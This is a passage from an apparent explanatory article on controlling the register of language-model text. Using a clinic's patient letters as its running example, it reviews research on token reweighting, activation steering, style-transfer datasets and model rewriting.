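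An and colleagues tested this on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The larger model rewrote news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level, and GPT-4o correctly identified the level of 84.5 percent of the results. Prompting the same model for the level gave 37.1 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing. For politeness, the method scored 77.2 percent and prompting scored 56.7 percent. Human readers recognised the intended reading level in 63 to 78 percent of texts, depending on the level.

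A strength factor of 4.5 worked better than 2.7, which gave 64.7 percent accuracy on reading level. Factors above 4.5 also did worse, because the software then favoured typical words that didn't fit the sentence.

The comparison with prompting has little bearing on current assistants, because they follow instructions far better than base models do. Reweighting now seems most useful to people who choose a base model for its more human-like writing, since it gives them more control than an opening passage alone. A simpler use is to block specific words. The software can set the probability of "venepuncture" to zero in patient letters, which is more dependable than asking the model to avoid it.

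Word counts miss sentence structure, which is also part of register, and they are affected by topic. Topic couldn't affect the scores much in the reading-level test, because the same articles existed at all three levels. But a clinic that compared its letters with its notes would find that "platelet" is typical of notes, and the software would then avoid the word even in letters where it is needed.

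### Building a steering vector

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, revises them in 32 successive layers, and then converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Researchers have found that some properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. Activation steering shifts the activations along such a direction.

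To find a direction for patient letters, the clinic could run a few hundred letters and a few hundred notes to doctors through the model and record the activations at one layer. It would then average each group and subtract:

v = average for letters − average for notes

The result is a steering vector. While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of it at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for the current token and α sets the strength. Suppose the list had three numbers instead of 4,096, and the letters averaged (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) and the notes (0.2, 0.4, 0.5). Then v would be (0.6, −0.6, 0). The third number is the same in both groups, so steering doesn't affect it. An α of 0.5 adds (0.3, −0.3, 0) to the activations of every token, and a negative α pushes the text towards the register of the notes.

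All the later layers process the altered activations, so one addition can change word choice, sentence length and punctuation together, whereas reweighting has to influence these features one word at a time.

Subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups, including those unrelated to register. If most of the letters are about appointments and most of the notes are about test results, the vector will also push the model towards writing about appointments. The clinic would isolate register better by using pairs of texts with the same content, such as a letter and a note about the same clotted sample.

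How well steering works also depends on when the clinic records the activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only the source of the activations, and the results changed substantially in three instruction-tuned models. The strongest vectors came from the moment when the model was about to produce or continue the wanted behaviour. Whether the behaviour appeared in the source text did not by itself explain success. The clinic could therefore try activations from the end of a request for a patient letter, as well as averages over finished letters.

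### An informal direction shared by several languages

Researchers can also find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, has its own direction, and researchers work out what it stands for from the texts in which it is active.

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used this method to look for informal register in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. To avoid finding features that merely detect slang words, they collected 8,621 examples, in English, Hebrew and Russian, of words that have both a literal and a slang sense. "Fire", for instance, appears in a sentence about a fire in London and in one that calls a film "straight fire", so the word alone doesn't distinguish the two senses. The sentences still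 differ in subject and mood, and the researchers accept that the features may partly reflect those differences.

For each of 131,072 features they calculated:

difference = share of slang uses in which it is active − share of literal uses in which it is active

One feature at layer 20 was active on 40.7 percent of English slang tokens and 1.0 percent of literal ones. The researchers listed the 100 features with the largest such differences in each of three languages, and ten features appeared on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7, so an overlap of ten is very unlikely to be chance. But 210 features appeared on only one list, so most of the model's representation of slang seems to be specific to each language, with a small part shared.

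They then averaged the directions of the ten shared features and steered with the result. The model completed 20 openings, such as "I think that", in nine languages and at six strengths from −150 to 100. GPT-4o-mini scored the completions for formality from 0 to 1. In the six languages that had played no part in finding the features (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic), average formality fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. Random features, which the researchers tried only in English and German, had almost no effect. The informal completions also used local slang instead of simply translating English expressions. For example, the Russian ones called a film a "bomb", which is praise in Russian.

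Steering towards formality worked less well than steering towards informality. In an additional English test with a strength of 150 in both directions, unsteered text scored about 0.42. Formal steering raised the score to 0.62, and informal steering lowered it to 0.17. In German, the score started at 0.49, rose to 0.66 with formal steering and fell to 0.21 with informal steering. This is probably because the features came from slang, and text without slang isn't necessarily formal. For example, under formal steering, the model continued "Yo, that party was" with "a lot of fun", which is plain English but not formal.

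About 10 percent of the completions switched to another language, nearly always English, and more often when the model was steered toward informal language. A clinic that steered its Hindi text messages this way would have to check the language of each one. At steering strengths above 100, a measure of the text's predictability worsened sharply, so the researchers used lower strengths in the main experiment.

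GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed moderately with human ratings in four languages (correlation 0.62), and nobody checked them in the other five. The experiment supports the idea that a model can have a partly shared representation of informality. It tested only single sentences in one model and didn't compare steering with asking for casual language.

### What a stronger push costs

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge steered text. They built a vector for each of six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments by subtracting the average activations for the other categories from the average for the target emotion. They added the vectors at every layer of a variant of Llama 3 8B, chosen because it responded to steering better than the standard version. The model answered 19 prompts, such as "Write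 a letter to your parents", at eight steering strengths.

The 190 raters scored each text from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for comprehensibility. The table shows the average scores when the researchers steered the model towards disgust or fear.

| Strength | Disgust | Comprehensibility | Fear | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
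| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Diallo and colleagues sensibly recommend a strength of about 0.15, beyond which texts become harder to understand. Most of the emotional effect, however, appeared above that strength. At 0.15, disgust had risen by 1.2 points out of a total rise of 4.1. Anger and sadness rose less than disgust and fear. Joy started higher and peaked at 0.30, and surprise didn't respond.

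The abstract gives effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear. These measure how much the ratings depended on the emotion the researchers were steering towards. The effect sizes for the strength of steering were smaller, at 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear.

Steering towards anger also raised ratings of disgust and sadness, and it changed the content of the answers. When the researchers asked for a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered answer described an office job, spaghetti and an evening of television. With anger at 0.2, the children wore the same clothes every day because their parents couldn't afford new ones. This fits the view that register and meaning can't be fully separated. If a clinic steered its letters towards sympathy, the letters might also start to describe an illness.

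*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. It tests them on Qwen3 in three sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and on SmolLM3 3B, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of each. The task was to include one of 60 topics, such as carrots or golf, in answers to general requests like "Tell a story".

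Steering could bring the topic into base models' text, but it made the text much less fluent. When steered towards carrots, SmolLM3 wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Steering also became less effective as the models got larger. It hardly worked in instruction-tuned models, whose answers stayed fluent and followed the request but mostly looked the same as answers without steering. Prompting and fine-tuning brought in the topics more reliably and kept the text more fluent.

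The same experiments showed that perplexity is a misleading measure of fluency in steered text, though many studies use it. Perplexity is low when another model can easily predict the text. Across 48 combinations of model and method, its correlation with an LLM judge's fluency scores was 0. Repetition is easy to predict, so a passage that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while the sensible question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.3.

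A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, had a correlation of 0.81:

type-token ratio = number of different words ÷ total number of words

The carrot sentence from SmolLM3 has six different words out of ten, for a ratio of 0.6. Repeating the sentence lowers the ratio to six out of twenty, or 0.3. A clinic could use this ratio to detect repetitive output automatically, but not a letter in the wrong register.

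Macocco and colleagues tested topics and toxicity but left style for future work, so their results bear only indirectly on register. Register could be easier to steer than topic, because any sentence can be made more or less formal, while a topic requires particular words that may not fit the text. Steering affected both Gemma-2-9B-IT and the Llama variant that Diallo and colleagues used, and both models are instruction-tuned. However, Kialy and colleagues gave Gemma unfinished sentences with no instruction that could work against the steering, and Diallo and colleagues picked their model because it was easy to steer. A clinic that gives an ordinary assistant a full request would probably see a weaker effect than either study found.

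Some of the damage may be avoidable. Most methods add the vector at every token. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, instead had the software decide at random for each token whether to add it:

h′ = h + mαv, where m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95 percent of the reduction in toxicity, and steering 70 percent kept over 75 percent of the increase in fear and sadness. The researchers plotted the side effects of steering for toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, where perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. For the reason just given, perplexity is a poor guide, but the repetition counts suggest that steering fewer tokens does less harm. The best strength tended to be higher when fewer tokens were steered, so anyone who changes p has to tune α again. Classifiers, rather than human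 readers, scored all the results.

### Steering against a plain instruction

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simply asking. They took 500 concepts for each layer they tested in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and tried to make each concept appear in answers to everyday requests. An LLM judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

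score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. This is a fair way to test steering because a text full of the concept is useless if it ignores the request.

Prompting averaged 0.894. The kind of vector described above, a difference between averages, scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. The best steering method, a vector trained on examples, scored 0.543, and fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter scored 0.615. Prompting scored about 0.7 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger one, while simple vectors improved little or not at all. Models now in use are far larger, so prompting probably has an even bigger advantage with them, though the experiment can't confirm that.

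The concepts came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and these labels tend to describe particular words rather than broader qualities such as register. Two later papers are more favorable to steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the poor result for sparse autoencoders, using the same 9-billion-parameter model and material from Stack Exchange forums. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering and studies its effect on the activations. The usual steering methods imitate this effect poorly because they add the same amount at every token. A version that learned how much to add at each token compared well with prompting on Wu and colleagues' benchmark and on personas, but prompting was better for complex instructions.

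Bas and Novak (2025) tested behaviours closer to register in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They tried to produce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, famous people and formatting habits. For each behaviour they built a vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| | Prompting | Steering |
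|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Stock characters | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Famous people | 89.1 | 51.4 |
| Coherence, all behaviours | about 88 | 49.3 |
| Relevance to the question, all behaviours | 78.6 and 82.4 | 44.0 |

The two relevance figures for prompting come from different models. The paper names these models inconsistently (the Llama one appears as both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 70B), so small differences in the table mean little. The losses in coherence and relevance are too large to explain that way. But they are averages over all trials, and a clinic that tuned the strength for a single purpose might do better.

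Bas and Novak conclude that steering works for general dispositions but not for behaviour that depends on specific knowledge. In their formatting tests, steering could produce double spacing but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters. If the distinction holds for register, steering would be a reasonable way to make the letter to Ms Okafor warmer. It would be poorly suited to the note to the doctor, which depends on knowing which abbreviations laboratories use and what a colleague can leave out.

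For most letters, then, the clinic should write a good prompt. Steering still has some advantages that could make it worthwhile, most clearly continuous control. The clinic can easily raise α by 10 percent, whereas it is hard to prompt for a letter that is 10 percent warmer. But equal increases in strength don't have equal effects on the reader. In Diallo and colleagues' ratings, raising the strength from 0.20 to 0.25 increased disgust by 1.33 points, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.30 increased disgust by 0.06. The clinic would therefore have to test several strengths on real readers for every vector it used.

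A vector also takes up no room in the prompt. A description of the house register and five sample letters might add a thousand tokens to every request, whereas steering adds only a little arithmetic. Steering might also help in long conversations. If an instruction loses influence because it becomes a smaller share of the text, a vector that the software adds at every token shouldn't weaken for the same reason. This is a guess, because the experiments here used single requests or short continuations.

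Steering may be better at removing a trait than adding one. When Macocco and colleagues tried to make models less toxic, all three steering methods beat prompting and fine-tuning, and instruction-tuned models were easier to steer than they had been with topics. Much of changing register is removing the default, so a vector that pushes away from the default would be worth testing, which none of these studies did.

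The last advantage, Diallo and colleagues argue, is that a vector can capture qualities people recognise but can't describe, directly from a collection of texts. The nurses at the clinic, for example, may know at once that a letter "doesn't sound like us" without being able to say why. However, the emotions Diallo and colleagues tested all have ordinary names.

The clinic could test the idea with letters it already has. It would list the facts in each nurse's letter, have the model write its own letter from the same facts, and subtract the average activations for the model's letters from the average for the nurses'. The facts would largely cancel out, leaving a vector that represents the difference between the nurses' letters and the model's default. The staff could then compare letters steered with that vector against letters the model writes when its prompt includes two or three of the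 nurses' letters as examples.

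## Rewriting a finished text

Often the text already exists, and the task is to change its register while keeping its meaning. For example, a receptionist may paste the laboratory's note to the doctor into a chatbot and ask for a version Ms Okafor can understand. Researchers call this task text style transfer, and sometimes count even praise or complaint as a style.

A good rewrite is in the target register, says what the original said and reads fluently. Any one of these is easy to achieve alone. If the receptionist sends Ms Okafor the laboratory's note unchanged, all of its meaning survives. If she sends a letter that a nurse wrote to another patient, the register is perfect and the English is fluent, but the letter is about somebody else's test. Bayes' rule shows how the requirements pull against each other:

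P(new text | old text, register) ∝ P(new text | register) × P(old text | new text)

P(new text | register) is high for text that is typical of the target register. P(old text | new text) is high if someone who had only the new text could plausibly have arrived at the old one, so it is higher for rewrites that keep the meaning. The product is tiny both for the unchanged note, which keeps the meaning but is in the wrong register, and for the other patient's letter, which is in the right register but has the wrong meaning. Fluency needs a separate check, because "Dear Ms Okafor, we're so sorry, EDTA sample clotted on receipt!" has the facts and some signs of a letter, but no nurse would write it.

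*Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, by Yang and Carpuat, reports register and meaning scores for the task of making informal sentences about entertainment and music formal. Returning the input unchanged scored 0.064 for register and 0.868 for meaning, while returning the formal exemplar scored 0.999 for register and 0.007 for meaning. The meaning score is only a rough guide, and even identical texts score below 0.9 on it. Rewrites by people scored 0.921 for register and 0.877 for meaning, so a text can satisfy both requirements.

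### From paired sentences to prompts

The obvious way to teach a model to rewrite is to show it pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two registers, such as "gotta redo ur blood test" and "We need to repeat your blood test". In 2018 Rao and Tetreault published a large collection of such pairs, GYAFC (Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus). People made the pairs by taking informal sentences from the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers and rewriting them formally. The corpus has about 100,000 sentences labelled formal, which are about either entertainment and music or family and relationships. It became the standard test of formality rewriting.

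Few other registers have collections of paired texts. *RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026) lists collections for expert and lay medical text, biblical prose, Shakespearean English and the removal of insults. Nobody has made one for a clinic's notes and letters.

Researchers looked for ways to learn from unpaired texts. Early neural systems turned a sentence into numbers, tried to separate those that represented its content from those that represented its style, and combined the content with a different style. STRAP, a simpler system from 2020, paraphrased the input to remove its style, then rewrote the paraphrase with a small model trained on the target style. Each new target style needed its own model.

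In 2022 Reif and colleagues showed that a very large language model could rewrite text without style-specific training, by following instructions such as "make this melodramatic". People can prompt for any register they can name, but models given no examples tend to copy much of the input and leave its style unchanged, according to *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (Lai, Hangya and Fraser, 2024). Larger models may copy less.

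### Making pairs by round-trip translation

Liu and Koehn found a way to train on pairs when only the target register is available. They translate each sentence into another language and back. Translation systems learn from huge collections of general text, so they tend to keep the content and replace distinctive wording with something generic. A sentence from one of the nurses' letters might change like this (the example is invented):

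> Nurse: We couldn't finish the blood test you had on 3 March, because your sample clotted in the tube.

> After German and back: We could not complete the blood test of 3 March because your sample had clotted in the tube.

The generic version becomes the input and the nurse's sentence becomes the answer. A model trained on thousands of these pairs learns to turn generic English into the nurses' English, and every answer it trains on is real text from the target register. The clinic would need only its letters, with no matching notes.

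Liu and Koehn trained their own translation systems on 1.1 billion German-English and 241 million Chinese-English sentence pairs. They translated every English sentence into each language and back, which gave two inputs for each answer. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the results with a low-rank adapter. The software also translates each new text out of English and back before the model rewrites it, so the model always starts from the kind of English it saw in training.

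They tested four targets, and a separate classifier judged how many of the outputs belonged to each.

| Target | Input unchanged | Prompt with five similar examples | Trained, no examples | Trained, three similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert medical text | 11% | 40% | 71% | 80% |
| Shakespearean English | 1% | 77% | 84% | 84% |
| Formal English (GYAFC) | 15% | 52% | 59% | 64% |
| Text without insults | 1% | 79% | 82% | 94% |

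Training helped most with expert medical text, which depends on specialised vocabulary. After this training, even OPT, an old model with 2.7 billion parameters, beat the prompted Llama on three of the four targets. All of these models are small by current standards, so the table can't show how much training would improve a leading assistant.

Liu and Koehn measured content with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human rewrite. The unchanged medical input scored 14.0, higher than any system's output, because expert and lay versions of the same sentence share many words. The trained model scored higher than the prompted one on both medical text (13.6 to 9.6) and formal English (24.8 to 19.3).

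Putting new texts through the round trip raised the share of outputs in the target style for all four targets, by up to 11 percentage points, but lowered BLEU for all four, by up to 2.5 points. Translation loses some meaning, which also damages the training pairs. If the translation drops "3 March" from the nurse's sentence, the pair trains the model to add a date that the input doesn't mention. A clinic that used this method would have to remove such pairs, for instance by checking that every number and name in the answer also appears in the input.

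A list of preferred terms can repair part of the damage. It raised BLEU for Shakespearean English by another 2.6 points, because that style depends on fixed words and characters' names. It didn't help with formality, which depends more on sentence structure.

### How formal is "formal"?

Pairs written by people can also be faulty. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the formal half of GYAFC is not formal.

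A standard formality classifier classified as formal 91.1 percent of the roughly 100,000 sentences that GYAFC labels formal. GPT-4o, given a stricter definition and a sample of 1,000 of these sentences, classified only 98 (9.8 percent) as formal. Under the stricter definition, informal sentences contain slang, emoji, interjections or errors. Formal sentences contain none of these, avoid contractions and direct address, and use hedges, passives or nouns made from verbs. Everything in between is casual, including "Blue is my favorite color", which GYAFC labels formal.

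The fault comes from how people made the pairs. They started from an informal sentence and made it more formal, and most of them only corrected the spelling and took out the slang. A sentence labelled formal is therefore more formal than the original, but it may not be very formal. Raters gave GYAFC's formal sentences an average of only 0.38 on a formality scale from −3 to 3.

The strict definition is open to dispute. "The clinic will close at noon on Friday" has no hedge, passive or noun made from a verb, so it counts as casual under the rules, but it would look normal in an official notice. The 9.8 percent figure therefore depends heavily on where the rules separate casual from formal. The average human rating of 0.38 is better evidence because it doesn't rely on these rules.

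As a remedy, Yu and colleagues built a data set of 1,500 sentences, each in a formal, a casual and an informal version. They took the casual sentences from GYAFC, had GPT-4o write the other two versions, and had people check and revise them. Rewriting a casual sentence formally takes a smaller change than rewriting an informal one, and a casual sentence usually has all its parts. An informal sentence may be a fragment such as "unless it's with the wrong man", and a formal rewrite then requires guessing what "it" is.

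GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, was trained on different data and asked to make informal sentences formal. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and false cases.

| Training data | F1, informal to formal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| GYAFC | 0.06 |
| Direct rewrites by GPT-4o, without the casual step | 0.83 |
| Three-level data | 0.88 |

The model did much worse at this task after training on GYAFC than with no training, presumably because it learned to stop at casual. The casual step explains little of the recovery, since direct rewrites had already raised the score to 0.83. That step mattered more for T5-large, an older model, which scored 0.20 with direct rewrites and 0.51 with three levels.

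The same definition of "formal" shaped the training data, the instructions to the model and the scoring. A score of 0.88 shows that the model learned this definition, but some of its output is poor. For example, it turned "good god how old are you" into "One may wonder about the age of the individual in question." Nominalisations score well under this definition, and models already overuse them by default, so "necessitating a repeat collection" would probably score well too. A clinic therefore has reason to read the answers in a data set before training on it, because a label such as "formal" or "patient-friendly" may mean only that somebody made a sentence slightly more formal or patient-friendly than it was.

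### Describing the exemplar before rewriting

When a person can't name the register but has a text written in it, the simplest prompt gives the model the exemplar and asks it to rewrite the input in the same way. Yang and Carpuat compared this with a method that has three steps:

1. The model reads the input and the exemplar and explains how they differ on Biber's dimensions of register variation.
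2. It condenses the explanation into a list of adjectives, such as "informal, conversational".
3. It rewrites the input to fit the adjectives, without seeing the exemplar again.

They also tried a version without the contrast, in which the model analyses only the exemplar. A third comparison was with STYLL, an earlier method that paraphrases the input neutrally and then asks for adjectives describing the exemplar's author, without mentioning register.

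The model was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and each exemplar was 16 joined GYAFC sentences. The table gives the register and meaning scores for entertainment and music.

| Method | To formal: register | To formal: meaning | To informal: register | To informal: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.476 | 0.378 | 0.869 | 0.359 |
| STYLL | 0.554 | 0.280 | 0.533 | 0.279 |
| Register analysis of the exemplar | 0.347 | 0.580 | 0.707 | 0.538 |
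| Register analysis with contrast | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.482 | 0.535 |

Contrasting the exemplar with the input clearly worked best for informal-to-formal rewriting. It nearly doubled the simple prompt's register score and kept more of the meaning. The order reversed for formal-to-informal rewriting, where the simple prompt had the highest register score and analysing the exemplar alone beat contrasting it with the input. The pattern was the same for sentences about family and relationships.

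Yang and Carpuat's explanation fits what Yu and colleagues found a year later. GYAFC's formal sentences are formal only in comparison with the informal ones. When the model was given the formal sentences alone, it often labelled them "informal" and then rewrote the input in the wrong direction. Including informal sentences for contrast made the intended direction clear. GYAFC's informal sentences are full of slang and abbreviations, so the model could identify them without a comparison, and the contrast may only have interfered.

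The simple prompt's high score for informal rewriting is inflated, because the model copied from the exemplar. In one case, the input was a comment about a footballer, but the rewrite began with "Log in you damned ones!", a line from the exemplar. A classifier that looks for informal language would count that line toward the score. Copying is less likely with the three-step method, since the model no longer has the exemplar when it writes.

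A word-overlap score shows how common the copying was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simple prompt's formal rewrites overlapped with the exemplar by 0.299, against 0.087 for the contrast method and 0.071 for human rewrites, which can overlap only by chance. (These figures are from the paper's appendix, because its main table prints the medical results in this column by mistake.)

Copying was far worse in a medical test. The input was the abstract of a medical review, and the exemplar was a plain-language summary of a different review. The simple prompt's output had an overlap of 0.864 with the exemplar, so the model had mostly copied the summary of the wrong review. Readability scores alone would not have revealed this, because the output had a US school grade of 11.8, down from 12.8 for the original abstracts. The contrast method reached 11.5, the same as summaries written by people, and its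 overlap of 0.251 was no higher than theirs. Analysing the exemplar alone raised the grade to 14.6, because the model tended to describe the plain-language summaries as "technical".

A clinic runs the same risk if it gives a model another patient's letter as an example. A sentence copied from that letter could state a wrong diagnosis or breach the other patient's privacy. The clinic can reduce the risk by having the model describe the letter, then removing the letter before the model rewrites the text.

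The adjectives used to describe the target style also affect whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. STYLL's most frequent descriptions of Reddit posts included "sarcastic" and "humorous", while the register analysis mostly produced "informal", "conversational" and "colloquial". A model can make a sentence more conversational without changing its meaning, but to make it sarcastic it usually has to add an attitude. STYLL's rewrite of the comment about the footballer added that he was the "bread and butter of the team".

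Yang and Carpuat repeated only the imitation of Reddit authors on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The larger model kept more of the meaning, and the differences between the methods were similar. Current assistants are much larger and may copy less of the exemplar when given a simple prompt. A program can easily check for copying by searching the output for phrases from the exemplar.

### The rewriter's own register

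A rewrite can also introduce the model's default register when nobody asked for it. Lee (2026) shows this in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, using 100 Korean abstracts that journals published in 2019, early enough to be free of model influence. He asked two recent models, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, to polish the abstracts without changing the content. In a separate test, he called the abstracts rough drafts and asked the models to rewrite them to submission standard.

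The table shows the percentage of abstracts that contain each word, with gpt-5.6-luna's figure before Claude's. The last column is for real abstracts from 2026, and models probably helped write many of them.

| Word | 2019 originals | Polished | Rewritten | Real 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sisahada* (suggest) | 9 | 11, 16 | 23, 27 | 22 |
| *hwagindoeda* (be confirmed) | 3 | 9, 9 | 25, 35 | 21 |
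| *gyumyeonghada* (elucidate) | 3 | 10, 10 | 21, 32 | 14 |
| *dansunhada* (mere) | 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 7 | 12 |
| *araboda* (look into) | 9 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The original abstracts had been published in journals, so they already met submission standard, and the instruction gave little reason to replace "look into" with "elucidate". Lee describes rewriting as moving a text about halfway from the 2019 to the 2026 register on frequent words, and less on rare ones. But for "suggest", "be confirmed" and "elucidate", the rewritten abstracts reached or passed the 2026 level. With only 100 abstracts, any one figure could be off by about nine points, but the overall direction is clear.

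Each model also tended to add different words. EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model from late 2024, rewrote 60 of the same abstracts and put *tamguhada* (explore) into 43 percent of them. None of the originals contained it, and the two newer models used it in only 1 or 2 percent.

Personal stories change in a similar way. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 first-person stories from sources such as Reddit and recorded conversations. He measured 13 features, and all three models shifted each one in the same direction. The rewrites had fewer contractions, fewer uses of "I", longer words and a more varied vocabulary. This happened even when the prompt was only "Please rewrite the following story."

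Asking the models to keep the author's voice made the changes 32 percent smaller but didn't reverse them. The request did more to prevent additions, such as dramatic phrasing, than to preserve what the models tend to remove. This matters for the clinic because contractions and "we" are much of what makes a letter sound like a nurse wrote it. A nurse who asks a model to improve her draft should probably name the features to keep, although van Nuenen tested only a general request about voice.

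Lee found that polishing changed far fewer words than rewriting did, which suggests asking for no more than the text needs. But models can still change more than they were asked to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models told to correct only the grammar of student essays frequently changed the writer's conclusion.

### Drafting first or writing for the situation from the start

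Rewriting is also an option when no text exists yet. The clinic could have a model draft a plain account of the clotted sample and then rewrite it for the doctor and for Ms Okafor. Or it could give the model the facts and the situational profile and have it write each text directly.

The argument for drafting first is that deciding what to say and deciding how to say it are different problems. *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025) makes this argument for screenplays. A model that learns to turn an outline into a screenplay in one step has to improve story and format together, and an adjustment that helps one can harm the other. The paper's system therefore writes the story as a novel and then converts it into a screenplay, with separate training for each step. Some systems for personal writing revise the draft more than once. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*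 (2026), the model revises a draft to match a written profile of the author's style, scores the result against samples of the author's work and revises it again. The model is instructed not to change facts.

A direct comparison gives little support for drafting first and rewriting afterward. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (Nishida and Ishiguro, 2026) compares two ways of describing a photograph in one sentence that meets three targets: basic or advanced vocabulary, simple or complex syntax, and a length of 10 to 14 or 20 to 24 words. In the first, a model from the Qwen3-VL family described the photograph without any targets, and ACCESS, a rewriting system from 2020, then adapted the description to meet them. In the second, the Qwen model received the targets from the start. The table shows how many sentences met all the targets, with lengths up to two words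 outside the range accepted.

| Size of the Qwen model | Describe, then rewrite with ACCESS | Targets in the prompt | Targets in the prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 24% | 36% | 61% |
| 8 billion | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| 32 billion | 22% | 32% | 62% |

ACCESS is much older than the models it was compared with, so part of the gap probably reflects its age, and a current model might do better at rewriting its own descriptions. The comparison also used single sentences with targets a program can count, and a two-page letter may benefit more from being drafted first and then rewritten. Still, the comparison gives no reason to assume that the extra step helps.

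Some of a draft's register can also survive editing. The best evidence comes from human editors. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model drafts to suit their personal style, but the results were still closer to model text than to what the same people wrote unaided. The edited drafts also resembled other people's edited drafts more than their editors' own writing. A model that rewrites its own draft may move even less from its default register, since the same model wrote the draft.

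A draft can help even when the final text isn't based on it. Liu and Koehn's system writes a quick rewrite, uses it only to search for similar passages in the target register, and then rewrites the original input with those passages as examples. For the clinic, a bare list of facts is a better starting point than a finished draft, because it has almost no register to carry over and a nurse can check it once before the model uses it to write the note, the letter and the text message.

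### What the draft doesn't contain

Suppose the receptionist does paste in the laboratory's note, and the model rewrites it perfectly:

> Dear Ms Okafor, The sample for your full blood count on 3 March had clotted when it reached us, so we didn't analyse it. We can't rely on a platelet count from a clotted sample. Please arrange another blood test, and gently turn the tube upside down 8 to 10 times straight after your blood is taken.

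This invented letter has the right register, keeps every fact and reads well. It is also a bad letter. It tells a patient how to handle a laboratory tube, and it leaves her wondering whether clotted blood means she is ill and whom to call. A useful letter needs different content:

| Content | In the note | In a good letter | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample of 3 March clotted, so the test needs repeating | Yes | Yes | Reword it |
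| A platelet count would be unreliable | Yes | No | Leave it out |
| How to invert the tube | Yes | No | Leave it out |
| Clotting is not a sign of illness | No | Yes | Get it from a clinician |
| How to book | No | Yes | Get it from the clinic |
| She need not fast | No | Yes | Get it from somebody who knows the test |

A model can often work out what to omit if the prompt says who will read the letter, but it can't supply facts that the note leaves out. It may still write "there's no need to fast", because patient letters often say something similar. That happens to be true for this test, but for one that requires fasting, the same sentence would waste Ms Okafor's second visit too. Yu and colleagues describe this problem in single sentences. Their model had to make "or, what about blue and green?" formal without knowing the question it belonged to, and produced "Alternatively, what might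 be considered utilizing the colors blue and green?"

Rewriting the letter in the note's laboratory shorthand is no easier. The letter doesn't mention EDTA or platelets, so a model would have to leave them out or make them up. Plain versions can also fail expert readers in other ways. Nishida and Ishiguro cite a study by August and colleagues in which readers who knew a topic tended to overlook details such as a study's limitations when the summary was too plain.

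Strict rewriting also penalises the right changes. If the model drops the tube instructions and adds the reassurance, a score that compares the letter with the note will count both changes as errors of meaning. An instruction such as "don't change the content" has the same problem, because it preserves the facts in the note but also prevents the model from adding those Ms Okafor needs.

Rewriting works best when the reader's needs stay the same or shrink. The clinic can safely have a model turn a stiff letter into a plainer one for the same patient, or shorten it to a text message, because the letter already contains all the necessary information. For a new reader, the receptionist should include the missing facts in the prompt with the note. If she doesn't know what is missing, she can ask the model to list any information Ms Okafor would need that is missing from the note, and take that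 list to a nurse before anyone writes the letter.

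## Hitting the requested degree without changing anything else

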